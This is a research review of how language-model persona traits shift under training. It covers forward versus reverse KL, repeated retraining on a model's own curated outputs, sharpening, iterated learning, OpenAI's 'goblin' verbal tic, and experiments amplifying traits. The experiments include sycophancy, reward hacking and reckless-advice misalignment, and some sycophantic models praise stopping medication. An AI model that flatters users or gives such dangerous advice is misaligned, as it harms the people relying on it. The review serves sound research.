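Two studies trained personas with both mode-seeking and mass-covering objectives. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B four styles of reply: warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. Each style had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen model. The model with the adapter wrote a reply, and another model criticised it. A frozen copy, given the style description and the criticism, supplied the target probabilities. The loss excluded replies that needed no correction.

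The standard method used forward KL. When Shen and colleagues compared it with reverse KL after equal numbers of training steps, a judge model preferred the forward-KL replies in 55% of 499 comparisons, with ties counted as half. The sampling error is about two percentage points, so the advantage is small but probably real for these models. It came mainly from requests for an impersonal style, where forward KL won 68% when that style was requested alone and 69% when it was combined with thoroughness. There was no clear difference for the warm and concise styles.

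The reverse-KL adapters had lower entropy than the forward-KL adapters, as the first explanation predicts, and were closer to the teacher's entropy. The forward-KL adapters gave more probability to hedging words and used more of them in impersonal replies. With reverse KL, thorough replies were longer, but the judge did not prefer them for their length. Reverse KL may therefore strengthen some traits, although length is a crude measure of thoroughness. Win rates cannot show whether it does, because a judge asked which reply suits the user better may prefer the milder one.

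Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSPD*, worked on fictional characters. Their teacher saw a profile of about 2,000 tokens and their student a summary of about 100, so that the student had to learn the rest of the character during training. The teacher's uncertainty fell into two groups. At tokens that depended on the character, such as catchphrases or facts from the character's life, it was confident, while at greetings and other generic remarks many continuations were plausible. OSPD therefore mixes the two directions at each token:

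loss = (1 − a) × KL(student || teacher) + a × KL(teacher || student)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the teacher's entropy, so reverse KL dominates where the teacher is confident and forward KL dominates where it is not. Jin and colleagues' method for maths uses the same logic.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results were:

| | CharacterBench (1–5) | Persona consistency (1–5) | Self-awareness accuracy (%) |
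|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.00 | 2.90 | 59.4 |
| Forward KL only | 3.37 | 3.36 | 65.8 |
| Reverse KL only | 3.38 | 3.36 | 64.4 |
| Switching by confidence | 3.51 | 3.49 | 67.6 |

The first two columns are ratings by judge models on two role-playing benchmarks, and the third measures how accurately the model answers questions about its character's knowledge and style.

Forward and reverse KL scored almost the same on both consistency measures, which gives little support to Xu and colleagues' conclusion that forward KL loses precision and reverse KL loses diversity. Switching between the two scored 0.13 to 0.14 points higher than either alone, but each result comes from a single run. The source of the training text mattered more. Replacing the student's own dialogues with text from elsewhere, while keeping the switching loss, lowered the CharacterBench score by 0.22.

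On this evidence, the direction of the KL has a modest effect on how well a persona fits, and the effect depends on the persona. Neither study measured how often or how strongly the model expressed a trait under each direction, so the claim that reverse KL exaggerates traits remains largely untested.

### Opinions that outgrow their share of the data

In at least one clear case, a single round of training pushed a tendency past its target, and the overshoot did not depend on reverse KL. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. They built eleven training sets in which the share of answers from one group ranged from 0% to 100%, and trained three base models on them. Some models received only supervised fine-tuning, while others then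 received DPO, GRPO or both.

After each of these sequences, the models leaned further towards the majority opinion than the training data, at least on reworded versions of the training questions. The main score could create this effect artificially because it counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that gave one group's answer a probability of 70% on every question would score 100%. But the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, and when they tested the models on the training examples.

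This result fits poorly with all three explanations of narrowing. Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL on fixed text, and its optimum would reproduce the mixture in the data, yet it was among the sequences with the most amplification. The sequences that ended in GRPO, which learns from the model's own samples, had the least. The researchers suggest that GRPO gets little signal once most of its samples agree, which would limit how much more it can amplify an opinion that already dominates.

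On questions the training had not covered, the models still leaned towards the majority in the data, but less strongly. When the models reasoned before choosing an option, the balance of their answers stayed close to the balance in the training data.

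## The case that traits grow with each round

A small shift in a trait can become a large one if developers repeatedly train each new model on the previous model's outputs. The result depends on how they sample and filter those outputs. If developers train on a plain sample of the model's replies, the trait rate stays the same on average. If people or a reward model choose which replies to keep, the odds of a favoured trait grow every round. If the sampling settings favour likely outputs, each round sharpens the distribution, which makes some traits more common and eliminates others.

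### Retraining without selection

Suppose 2% of a model's replies show a trait, and developers train the next model on 10,000 of its replies. On average, 200 of these show the trait, so a model that copies its data perfectly will also show it about 2% of the time. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 14 replies, or 0.14 percentage points. These errors add up because each round starts from the previous result, but after five rounds the standard deviation is only about 0.3 points.

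Population geneticists call this neutral drift. Their standard model of it is the Wright–Fisher process, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that a model that only counts words follows exactly this process when it retrains on its own text. The expected frequency of each word stays the same, but a word missing from one round's sample disappears for good.

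Drift is more likely to eliminate particular expressions of a trait than the trait itself. A trait that appears in 2% of replies will almost certainly appear in a sample of 10,000, but a particular joke that appears in 0.01% of replies has a 37% chance of being absent. A model can therefore remain just as sarcastic while losing many of its ways of being sarcastic.

Real networks do not copy their data exactly. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) measured the difference and concluded that a real learner behaves like the Wright–Fisher process plus a bias. The study's sequence-generating networks assigned some probability to sequences they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than drift alone predicts. A network's bias could also make a trait more or less common without any selection.

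### Selection multiplies the odds

Users of image generators such as Midjourney usually get several images for one prompt and pick a favourite, and some training datasets contain only the favourites. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when developers repeatedly train on such picks. Each round has three steps:

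1. The current model produces K candidates.
2. A person picks one, and the chance of picking a candidate is proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward.
3. The next model trains on the picks by ordinary maximum likelihood, as in supervised fine-tuning.

If the next model fits the picks perfectly, the probability of an output y becomes

new p(y) = old p(y) × average of K exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + sum of exp(r) over the other K − 1 candidates]

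As K grows, the expression in square brackets approaches K times the model's average of exp(r), and K cancels:

new p(y) = old p(y) × exp(r(y)) / average of exp(r)

The denominator is the same for every output. Each round therefore contributes another factor of exp(r(y)), and after t rounds with the same reward

p_t(y) = p₀(y) exp(t × r(y)) / Z

The result after t rounds of picking and retraining is the optimum of reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty towards the initial model at β = 1/t. Five rounds therefore give the same result as fully optimised reinforcement learning at β = 0.2. Each extra round weakens the effective regularisation, even though no setting has changed. The training in each round is mass-covering, but the data become narrower each time.

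By the trait-odds formula, a trait whose replies all have the same reward advantage gains the same factor in its odds every round. Suppose that the advantage is 1 nat, which means that people prefer the reply with the trait in 73% of two-way comparisons. With many candidates, the odds then grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, per round. With only two candidates the growth is slower, because no output's probability can more than double in a round:

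| Rounds | Trait rate, many candidates | Trait rate, two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 75% | 12% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 54% |

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the loop converges to a model that produces only the highest-reward outputs, in their original proportions. This is the same kind of limit as Dymetman's filtered model, so a trait whose replies all earn the highest reward approaches 100% of outputs, and those replies lose variety only through drift.

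If people prefer strong expressions of a trait to mild ones, repeated selection also changes how strongly the trait is expressed. In the earlier example with mild and strong expressions, where the advantages divided by β are 0.5 and 2.5 nats, one round raises mild replies to 2.3% of the total and strong ones to 5.7%. After three rounds with many candidates, mild replies have fallen to 0.7% and strong ones have reached 90%.

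Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with an image model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small images in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and simulated choices reduced them to 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classes' shares of the output still grew more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A persona trait could grow as a similar side effect if it happens to accompany something raters like.

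### Mixing in reference data

A common safeguard is to include some data from the initial model, or from people, in every round. The trait rate then settles where the gain from selection equals the dilution from the reference data. If half the data in each round come from a reference source with a trait rate of 2%, and there are many candidates, the 1-nat trait reaches 13% after five rounds and eventually settles near 24%. With two candidates, it settles at 3.6%.

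The gap is large because a rare trait's growth compounds with many candidates but not with two. With many candidates, selection multiplies the trait's rate by about 2.7 and dilution halves the result, so the rate grows by 36% per round until the trait becomes common. With two candidates, selection multiplies the rate by at most 1.46, so after halving, the curated data alone cannot sustain the trait. When selection is strong enough to outweigh dilution, the rate in the reference data has little effect on the final level. Even if that rate were 0.01%, the trait would eventually settle near 21%.

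Ferbach and colleagues prove a bound on how far the model can move from the reference distribution, but only if the curated share of the data is below 1/K, which is half with two candidates and a quarter with four. In their image experiment, which used the classifier's confidence as the reward, a third of the data was curated. The classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose for a while and then levelled off. Mixing worked well there, but the theory doesn't guarantee the same for developers who pick the best of many samples.

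### Curators who disagree or change their preferences

The basic theory assumes that everyone has the same fixed preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) adds a group with a different reward, such as people paid by a competitor to pick bad outputs. Whether the model still improves by the genuine users' standards depends on the size of this group and on the covariance between the exponentials of the two rewards. If the covariance is positive, the average exponential of the genuine users' reward keeps rising. If it is negative, that average may fall or oscillate, and adding real data is not enough to prevent this.

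However, a rare trait can spread even when most curators dislike it. Suppose that 40% of curators favour a trait by 1 nat and 60% dislike it by the same amount. With many candidates, under their formula, the trait rises from 2% to 2.5% after one round and eventually settles near 28%. Curators who like the trait can find it among many candidates even when it is rare, while the others would mostly have picked replies without it anyway.

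*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets the preferences change as well. After each round, users' tastes move part of the way towards the average features of the model's current outputs. If training uses only curated outputs, this creates a second feedback loop, since people come to prefer what they see most often. An output with a large enough initial lead then takes over completely, and which output does so can depend on the starting point. With enough reference data, the final state of the model and its users no longer depends on where they started.

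The takeover proof covers only the last part of this process. It assumes that an output already makes up more than 75% of what the model produces and that users' preferences already match it closely, so it does not show that changing tastes would carry a trait from 2% to dominance. Wei and colleagues also ran experiments with image generators and with GPT-2, a small language model, on news text, but none concerned a persona.

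### Sharpening favours concentrated outputs

A model's outputs can also become less varied when nobody judges them. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which raises the next-token probabilities to the power 1/temperature and rescales them. At a temperature of about 0.83, the power is 1.2. If the next model learns the sharpened distribution and developers sample from it in the same way, the powers multiply, so five rounds have the same effect as raising the original probabilities to the power 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and rescaling them.

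For a choice between two alternatives, sharpening raises the odds to the same power. A 60/40 split becomes 73/27 after five rounds and 92.5/7.5 after ten. The change speeds up because sharpening multiplies the logarithm of the odds, whereas selection adds a fixed amount to it. Sharpening also works against anything that starts in the minority. After five rounds, the trait rates would be:

| | Trait that starts at 2% | Trait that starts at 60% |
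|---|---|---|
| Unselected samples | 2% on average | 60% on average |
| Selection with a 1-nat advantage, many candidates | 75% | 99.6% |
| Sharpening at power 1.2 | 0.006% | 73% |

The sharpening row treats the trait as one option and its absence as the other. In real text, the result depends on how likely the individual replies are. Suppose sixty different replies with a probability of 1% each show the trait, and four replies with a probability of 10% each don't. The trait rate is then 60%, and sharpening whole replies at power 1.2 lowers it to 49% after one round and 5% after five. A trait that a model expresses in many different ways can therefore shrink even when it starts in the majority. A stock phrase the model already uses in most replies is far more likely to grow.

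### Iterated learning

Researchers who study the evolution of language have for decades analysed a similar loop called iterated learning, in which each learner infers a language from the previous learner's utterances and then produces utterances for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assumed that each learner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible languages, and updates it with Bayes' rule. They found that learners who then choose a language at random, in proportion to the updated probabilities, converge to their prior whatever language the first learner spoke, while learners who always choose the most probable language tend to exaggerate the prior.

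In their example there are two languages, A and B, and the prior gives A a probability of 60%. Each learner hears one utterance. In half of all situations the two languages call for the same response, and speakers make an error 5% of the time. The chance of a switch in each generation is then:

| | From B to A | From A to B | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners who sample | 36% | 24% | 60% |
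| Learners who pick the most probable | 52.5% | 2.5% | 95% |

The large difference arises when the utterance fits both languages equally well. A learner who samples then chooses A 60% of the time, while one who picks the most probable language always chooses A. For the second learner, the strength of the preference hardly matters, since any prior for A between 50% and 95% leads to the same 95% share. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, likewise argue that passing a language on can magnify weak biases. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that a weak bias may be enough to make a feature nearly universal.

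If language models learn in this way, a trait that suits the model's existing biases could grow over many rounds even if nobody selects for it, and a trait that doesn't suit them would fade. More data per round slows the change. If a learner's prior carries as much weight as 100 replies, and the learner sees 10,000 new replies in each round, the trait rate moves about 1% of the remaining distance towards the prior per round, so it would take about 70 rounds to cover half the distance.

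It is unclear which kind of learner a language model resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, can amount to picking the most probable hypothesis. But the learners in their example must choose one language, while a language model can learn to produce a 60/40 mixture, so it does not have to exaggerate the more common option. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) used chains of prompts to estimate models' priors, though it cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes models that sample their answers from models that answer deterministically. For deterministic models, such a chain does not necessarily end at the prior.

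### Ten generations of language models

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested iterated learning on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on them. Only the text passed from one generation to the next, so every learner began with the same biases. The researchers kept either all the text, a random 70%, or the 70% that scored best on tests of whether it communicated its content clearly. They ran each condition five times.

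Without filtering, rare constructions disappeared first. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of their initial entropy, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Irregular verb forms became 43% less frequent in English as regular forms replaced them. Constructions that depend on the speaker's intent or on the conversation, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence structures. Devices like rhetorical questions also give a persona its tone, so this suggests that some traits would fade without selection.

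Without filtering, a measure of how systematically sentence form reflected meaning rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Random filtering made no clear difference, but quality filtering kept the score at 0.48 and limited the loss of irregular verbs to 15%. So selection can amplify the features of a model's language that curators like, and can also preserve features that unfiltered retraining would erode.

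Guo and colleagues take the similar final scores from natural text (0.31) and artificially regular text (0.33) as a sign that the models converged to their prior. However, the score for natural text was still falling steadily at the tenth generation, so it is unclear where it would have settled. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely tokens at each position, which sharpens the distribution in every round. The score peaked in the fourth generation at a temperature of 1 and in the second at 0.5, so sharpening sped up the process but was probably not its only cause. They did not measure persona traits.

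### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a growing habit in a widely used model. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1 launched, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not consider this alarming at the time.

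Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. The instructions for Nerdy described a playful mentor who doesn't take weighty subjects too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. The company found that in 76.2% of the datasets, this reward scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same tasks without them. Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of these words also rose without the instructions, by nearly the same proportion. One would expect this if training had multiplied the odds of these words by a similar factor in both settings.

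OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the samples that the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of these samples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

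OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and banned these creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

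This is good evidence that rewarding a general style can select for a narrow habit, and that the habit can spread beyond the setting where training rewarded it. There is much weaker evidence that reusing the model's own text made the habit grow. OpenAI found the words in the fine-tuning data but reported no comparison with a model trained without those examples. Because GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause, the reward itself may explain some of the habit's increase in that model. The model versions also differed in other ways, and the ChatGPT figures depend partly on what users asked and which personality they chose.

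The published increases are relative, so they do not show how common the words were. A 175% rise could be from 1 to 2.75 responses in every 100,000, or from 1 to 2.75 in every 1,000. The figures also do not show whether the models became more playful overall or less varied in other respects.

### How far a goblin habit spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on how traits spread between settings. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on replies that always mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) for each trained model. They then measured how often each model mentioned goblins under its training prompt and under others. They did the same for sycophancy, reward hacking and concise reasoning, training 120 models in total.

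The habit spread more widely when the training prompt kept the model's internal activations close to those of its default persona. The farther they were from the default, the more a behaviour tended to stay confined to its training prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. In a separate test, Qwen trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56% of replies with that prompt and 39% with other prompts.

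Earlier training also affected how far a later habit spread. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblins under one system prompt, the gap between that prompt and the others was 63.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.8 points when they had first trained the model on goblins without a system prompt. Much of this drop is unsurprising, because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins by default. But goblin training also reduced the gap for sycophancy in a later stage, from 20.7 points to 7.4. One round of training can therefore make it easier for the next round's habits to spread, even when the habits differ. These experiments used fixed supervised data, so they do not test whether a habit grows when a model trains on its own replies.

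Zhao and colleagues also reduced the habit's spread to other prompts by adding a forward-KL penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to its initial behaviour when there is no system prompt, but leaves it free to change under the training prompt. For the Qwen model trained as a helpful assistant, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. Replaying the initial model's replies during training worked about as well.

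## The case that traits persist or fade, and the experiments that test both

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, gave models one of seven traits and then trained each new model on the previous model's outputs. In most runs the trait held steady or faded. It grew reliably only under repeated DPO, and only when each round continued from the previous round's weights. Two other studies found that bias grew under simpler forms of retraining, but they generated their text differently and measured different things.

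### Seven traits and a 15-point threshold

The traits were bliss (a mystical, effusive tone), lucky (superstitious optimism), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment (taught with examples of reckless financial advice). In the seed round that began each run, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of one trait. That model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and the researchers trained the next model on its answers. In the supervised experiments, every new model normally started from the initial model, so only the text passed from one round to the next.

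For each trait, GPT-4o-mini scored the replies to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for both the trait and coherence. A run counted as amplification if its trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any round from the fourth onwards. The trait score combines how often the trait appears and how strongly, so a 50 could mean that half the replies show the trait strongly or that all of them show it moderately.

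### Supervised fine-tuning on replies

With 24 seed examples, the lucky trait grew when each round used 30 or 40 of the model's replies. With 26 seed examples, it fell to nearly zero by the sixth round. Adding two examples of a trait should not weaken it, so this reversal looks like chance.

Chance can change a trait's frequency a lot when each round uses only a few dozen replies. If half of a model's replies show a trait and each new model perfectly copies a random sample of 30 replies, the trait rate after four rounds has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. With 1,000 replies per round, it is about 3 points. In the experiments, the bliss score stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 replies per round. With enough seed examples, the trait lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing.

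Drift does not fully explain the growth, because some cases recurred. Roe and colleagues repeated the supervised runs that had amplified a trait, using new random seeds. When they kept the original seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats, though the rate ranged from zero for "lucky" to two-thirds for "hopelessness". When they also retrained the seed model, the trait grew in only 1 of 170.

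That last figure is weaker evidence about growth than it seems. For hopelessness, increasing the seed examples from 14 to 18 raised the seed model's score from about 5 to over 80. With a curve this steep, a retrained seed model often failed to pick up the trait at all, so there was nothing to grow. The steepness could also explain why hopelessness either rose sharply or vanished, since a small change in the training text can make a large difference to the next model.

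### Fine-tuning on documents

Future models may also pick up traits from AI-written text on the internet. To simulate this, the researchers had models write documents from neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and trained the next model on those documents. They tested the bliss, misalignment and Nvidia traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

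The trait grew in 12 of 270 runs (4.4%), including five for bliss, five for the Nvidia trait and two for misalignment. With Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but held or faded with 50. Some cases of growth also appeared with other batch sizes and learning rates, so they depended less on the exact settings than most of the supervised cases did. The 270 runs were a sweep over settings, all with little data, so 4.4% is not an estimate of how often traits would grow in pretraining.

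### The exception: repeated DPO

The DPO experiments added a preference between two replies to each prompt. In the seed round, the chosen replies were 100 examples of the trait, and the rejected ones were the initial model's answers to the same prompts. In each later round, the latest model wrote the chosen replies and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. This setup imitates users who always prefer the newest version of the model.

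When each round continued from the previous weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct became steadily more superstitious (the "lucky" trait) in every run with at least 80 pairs per round. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Early scores for superstition and bliss were close to the initial model's, so most of the growth came in rounds that contained no seed examples. Superstition also grew when the rejected replies came from the model two rounds back instead of the initial model.

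When each round restarted from the initial model, the scores mostly stayed flat. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each round, and its score stopped rising after the second round.

### Stronger traits in more varied text

Roe and colleagues tested whether the model's outputs became less varied as the trait grew. They measured the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy per token, or the effective number of choices for the next token. In the lucky runs it rose along with the trait, so the model was not settling on one way of being superstitious. Like token entropy, the branching factor can rise through wording alone, but the result shows that a trait can grow while the output distribution spreads out.

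In three runs with large datasets and weak regularisation, coherence and branching factor both dropped sharply after the second or third round. The style deteriorated even in more successful runs. The bliss model, for example, ended up writing strings of very short sentences.

Coherence fell further in the supervised and document runs where traits grew. The lucky model scored near the maximum for its trait by filling its replies with lucky emojis, and the hopeless models repeated apologies or single words. If a judge scores such text as an extreme form of the trait, the growth looks more meaningful than it is.

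### Two studies in which bias grew

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. In each of ten further rounds, the current model continued every headline and 64-token block of the real articles, and they trained the next model on the continuations. A classifier labelled 53.7% of the articles generated by the first model, which was trained on real news, as right-leaning. The share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round and then levelled off.

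In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) used Qwen2.5-0.5B and about 28,000 short biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. After training on the human-written biographies, the model wrote new ones for five rounds, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real biography or by following three real examples. To measure bias, they asked the model to pick the right profession from two options. They compared its accuracy on men's and women's biographies within each profession and combined the differences into one gap, with zero meaning equal accuracy.

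The gap was 13.2 percentage points after the initial training on human text. It then changed as follows, with MMLU, a general-knowledge test, as a check on the model's abilities:

| | Gap after one more round | Highest gap | Final gap | Final MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| Continuations, weights carried over | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Continuations, restarted | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
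| Written from examples, weights carried over | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6 |
| Written from examples, restarted | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3 |

The flat result for human text suggests that the synthetic text, rather than repeated training, widened the gap. However, the study also measured the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to men's and women's biographies. That difference grew almost as much with human text (from 0.093 to 0.103) as with synthetic text and carried-over weights (to 0.106).

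Neither study measured a trait the way Roe and colleagues did. The accuracy gap can widen because a model gets worse at recognising, say, male nurses, without any change in how often it writes about them. The GPT-2 figure is a share of outputs, like a trait rate, but it measures a leaning the model already had. The seven traits were new habits that the researchers added with a few examples, and a model that restarts from its initial weights tends strongly to lose such habits.

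### Whether something selects for the trait

Wang and colleagues generated their text deterministically. If they used the usual method, always taking the most probable token, they applied the most extreme form of sharpening. When right-leaning phrasing is already slightly more probable than the alternatives, sharpening can widen the gap without anyone selecting for it.

They also simulated a loop with 100,000 samples per round, which makes sampling error negligible. Each round weighted the samples by their probability under the current distribution, which squares the distribution and so sharpens it. The bias grew with these weights, but the distribution stayed stable without them. The simulation therefore shows that bias can grow without sampling error, but only when something else favours likely outputs.

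Sharpening was weaker in the biography study, which sampled at a temperature of 0.9. In the restarted runs with continuations, nearly all the increase came in the first synthetic round. This looks more like a single shift from human to synthetic text than a trait that compounds. In the restarted runs with examples, the increase was more gradual, from 16.4 to 19.7 by the fourth round, which fits the case for growth better.

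Reusing the same random numbers in each round can have a similar effect. In *Break Step* (2026), seven models retrained on their own continuations quickly lost diversity when the sampler did this, but all seven kept their diversity when each request had its own random seed. Some reports of rapid narrowing may therefore reflect how the researchers sampled the text.

Without selection, a tendency may drift towards the level the model would produce anyway, as in iterated learning. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) tested this without retraining in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*. They had Gemma-2-2b-it write new instructions from its earlier ones for three generations. On a measure based on sentence embeddings, the share of gender-stereotyped instructions rose from 8% to 11% when it started low, and fell from 27% to 20% when it started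 high. But a second measure, which counted pairings of pronouns and occupations, rose from 20% to 34% in the low-bias set and hardly changed in the high-bias set. Bias can therefore appear to settle or to grow, depending on the measure.

The preference in the DPO experiments selects much more strongly, because it favours anything that distinguishes the latest model from the initial one. This resembles the repeated picking in Ferbach and colleagues' theory and, less closely, the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins.

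### Whether the weights carry over

Selection was not enough for steady growth in the experiments by Roe and colleagues. Nor was carrying over the weights:

| | Each round restarts | Weights carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **No preference between replies** | Traits mostly hold or fade | No growth with documents; hopelessness grows in some runs, as it does after restarts |
| **Preference for the latest model** | Traits mostly hold | Traits grow, some strongly |

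The comparison without a preference covers fewer cases than the one with it. The researchers carried weights over only for hopelessness in supervised training, and only with Qwen3-4B-Instruct in document training.

DPO's loss helps to explain why restarting matters. When one model writes all the chosen replies and another writes all the rejected ones, complete training would give

new model ∝ starting model × (latest model / initial model)^(1/β)

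where the starting model is also the reference model for that round. If the latest and initial models differ only in how often they show a trait, the round adds the difference in their log-odds, divided by β, to the starting model's log-odds. Suppose the initial rate is 2%, the latest rate is 5% and β is 0.1. A single round of complete training would then raise the trait above 99%, even after a restart.

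The real runs stopped far short of that. Most used a low learning rate and made one pass over at most 160 pairs per round, and the scores rose over several rounds. If a round can add at most 1 nat to the log-odds, a trait grows from 2% to 75% in five rounds when the weights carry over, as in the example of repeated picking. With restarts, it never exceeds 5.3%, because each round begins again from 2%.

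On this account, restarting works because it stops small changes from adding up, and it would protect less if developers trained each new model for longer. This is also why the theory of repeated picking, which assumes that every new model fits its data perfectly, predicts growth even without carried-over weights. The restarted DPO run with more training per round partly supports this, although the rise ended after two rounds.

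Proskurina and colleagues found that restarting made less difference. With continuations, restarting gave a peak gap of 18.3 points instead of 20.4, and with examples it gave 19.7 instead of 18.8. Their models trained on about 28,000 biographies per round, so the text alone could pass on much more than 30 replies could. The GPT-2 study is hard to use on this point because it is unclear whether each round began from the previous model or the original one.

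### Whether outside data enter the loop

The GPT-2 experiments give the most direct test of mixing in real data. When Wang and colleagues included 10% of the real articles in each round, the share of right-leaning articles was 41.9% in the tenth round, down from 53.7% at the start. Keeping the training data from all earlier rounds gave 42.7%. Both methods also prevented most of the loss of text quality.

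They then repeated the experiment with GPT-2 fine-tuned only on articles from centrist outlets. This time, mixing in 10% real articles preserved text quality, but the share of centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The researchers conclude that real data can prevent model collapse without preventing bias from growing. But here the real articles all came from centrist outlets, so they pulled the model towards centrism. Both experiments fit the simpler rule that outside data pull a trait towards its rate in those data.

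The biography study also included human text in every round, through the openings or the examples. The gap grew even with 30-token openings, when the model wrote only about half of each biography. Human biographies already link gender to profession, so these openings were not a neutral reference.

After the seed round, the prompts were the only outside text in Roe and colleagues' loops. Restarting from the initial model had a similar effect to mixing in ordinary data, since each new model began training with the initial model's habits. Roe and colleagues suggest alternating DPO with supervised fine-tuning on a fixed, curated dataset, but did not test this.

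### Whether incoherence stops the growth

Roe and colleagues describe the loss of coherence as a natural defence. A model that answers every question with emojis is obviously broken, so a developer would notice and not use its outputs. A trait receded in this way in the biography run with weights carried over and biographies written from examples, where the gap peaked in the second round and then returned almost to its starting level. By then, MMLU accuracy had fallen to 24.6%, about the same as guessing among four options.

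However, the defence can come late or not at all. In the same study's runs with continuations, the gap was still 19.4 points in the fifth round, when the model's MMLU score remained above chance. The gap first rose when MMLU scores had hardly changed, so a developer who watched only general ability would have missed it. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, would have misled the developer, because it improved as the GPT-2 model's articles turned into repetitions of "the president" and also improved in the biography runs.

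Supervised training can also strengthen a trait without making the text unreadable. Some models became more sycophantic but stayed fluent, praising plans to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils. The judge also found most of the superstitious models coherent after repeated DPO. In the GPT-2 study, real articles kept the text readable while the centrist share grew. Removing incoherent text from the training data might therefore weaken the natural defence without stopping the trait.

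### The direction of the divergence over several rounds

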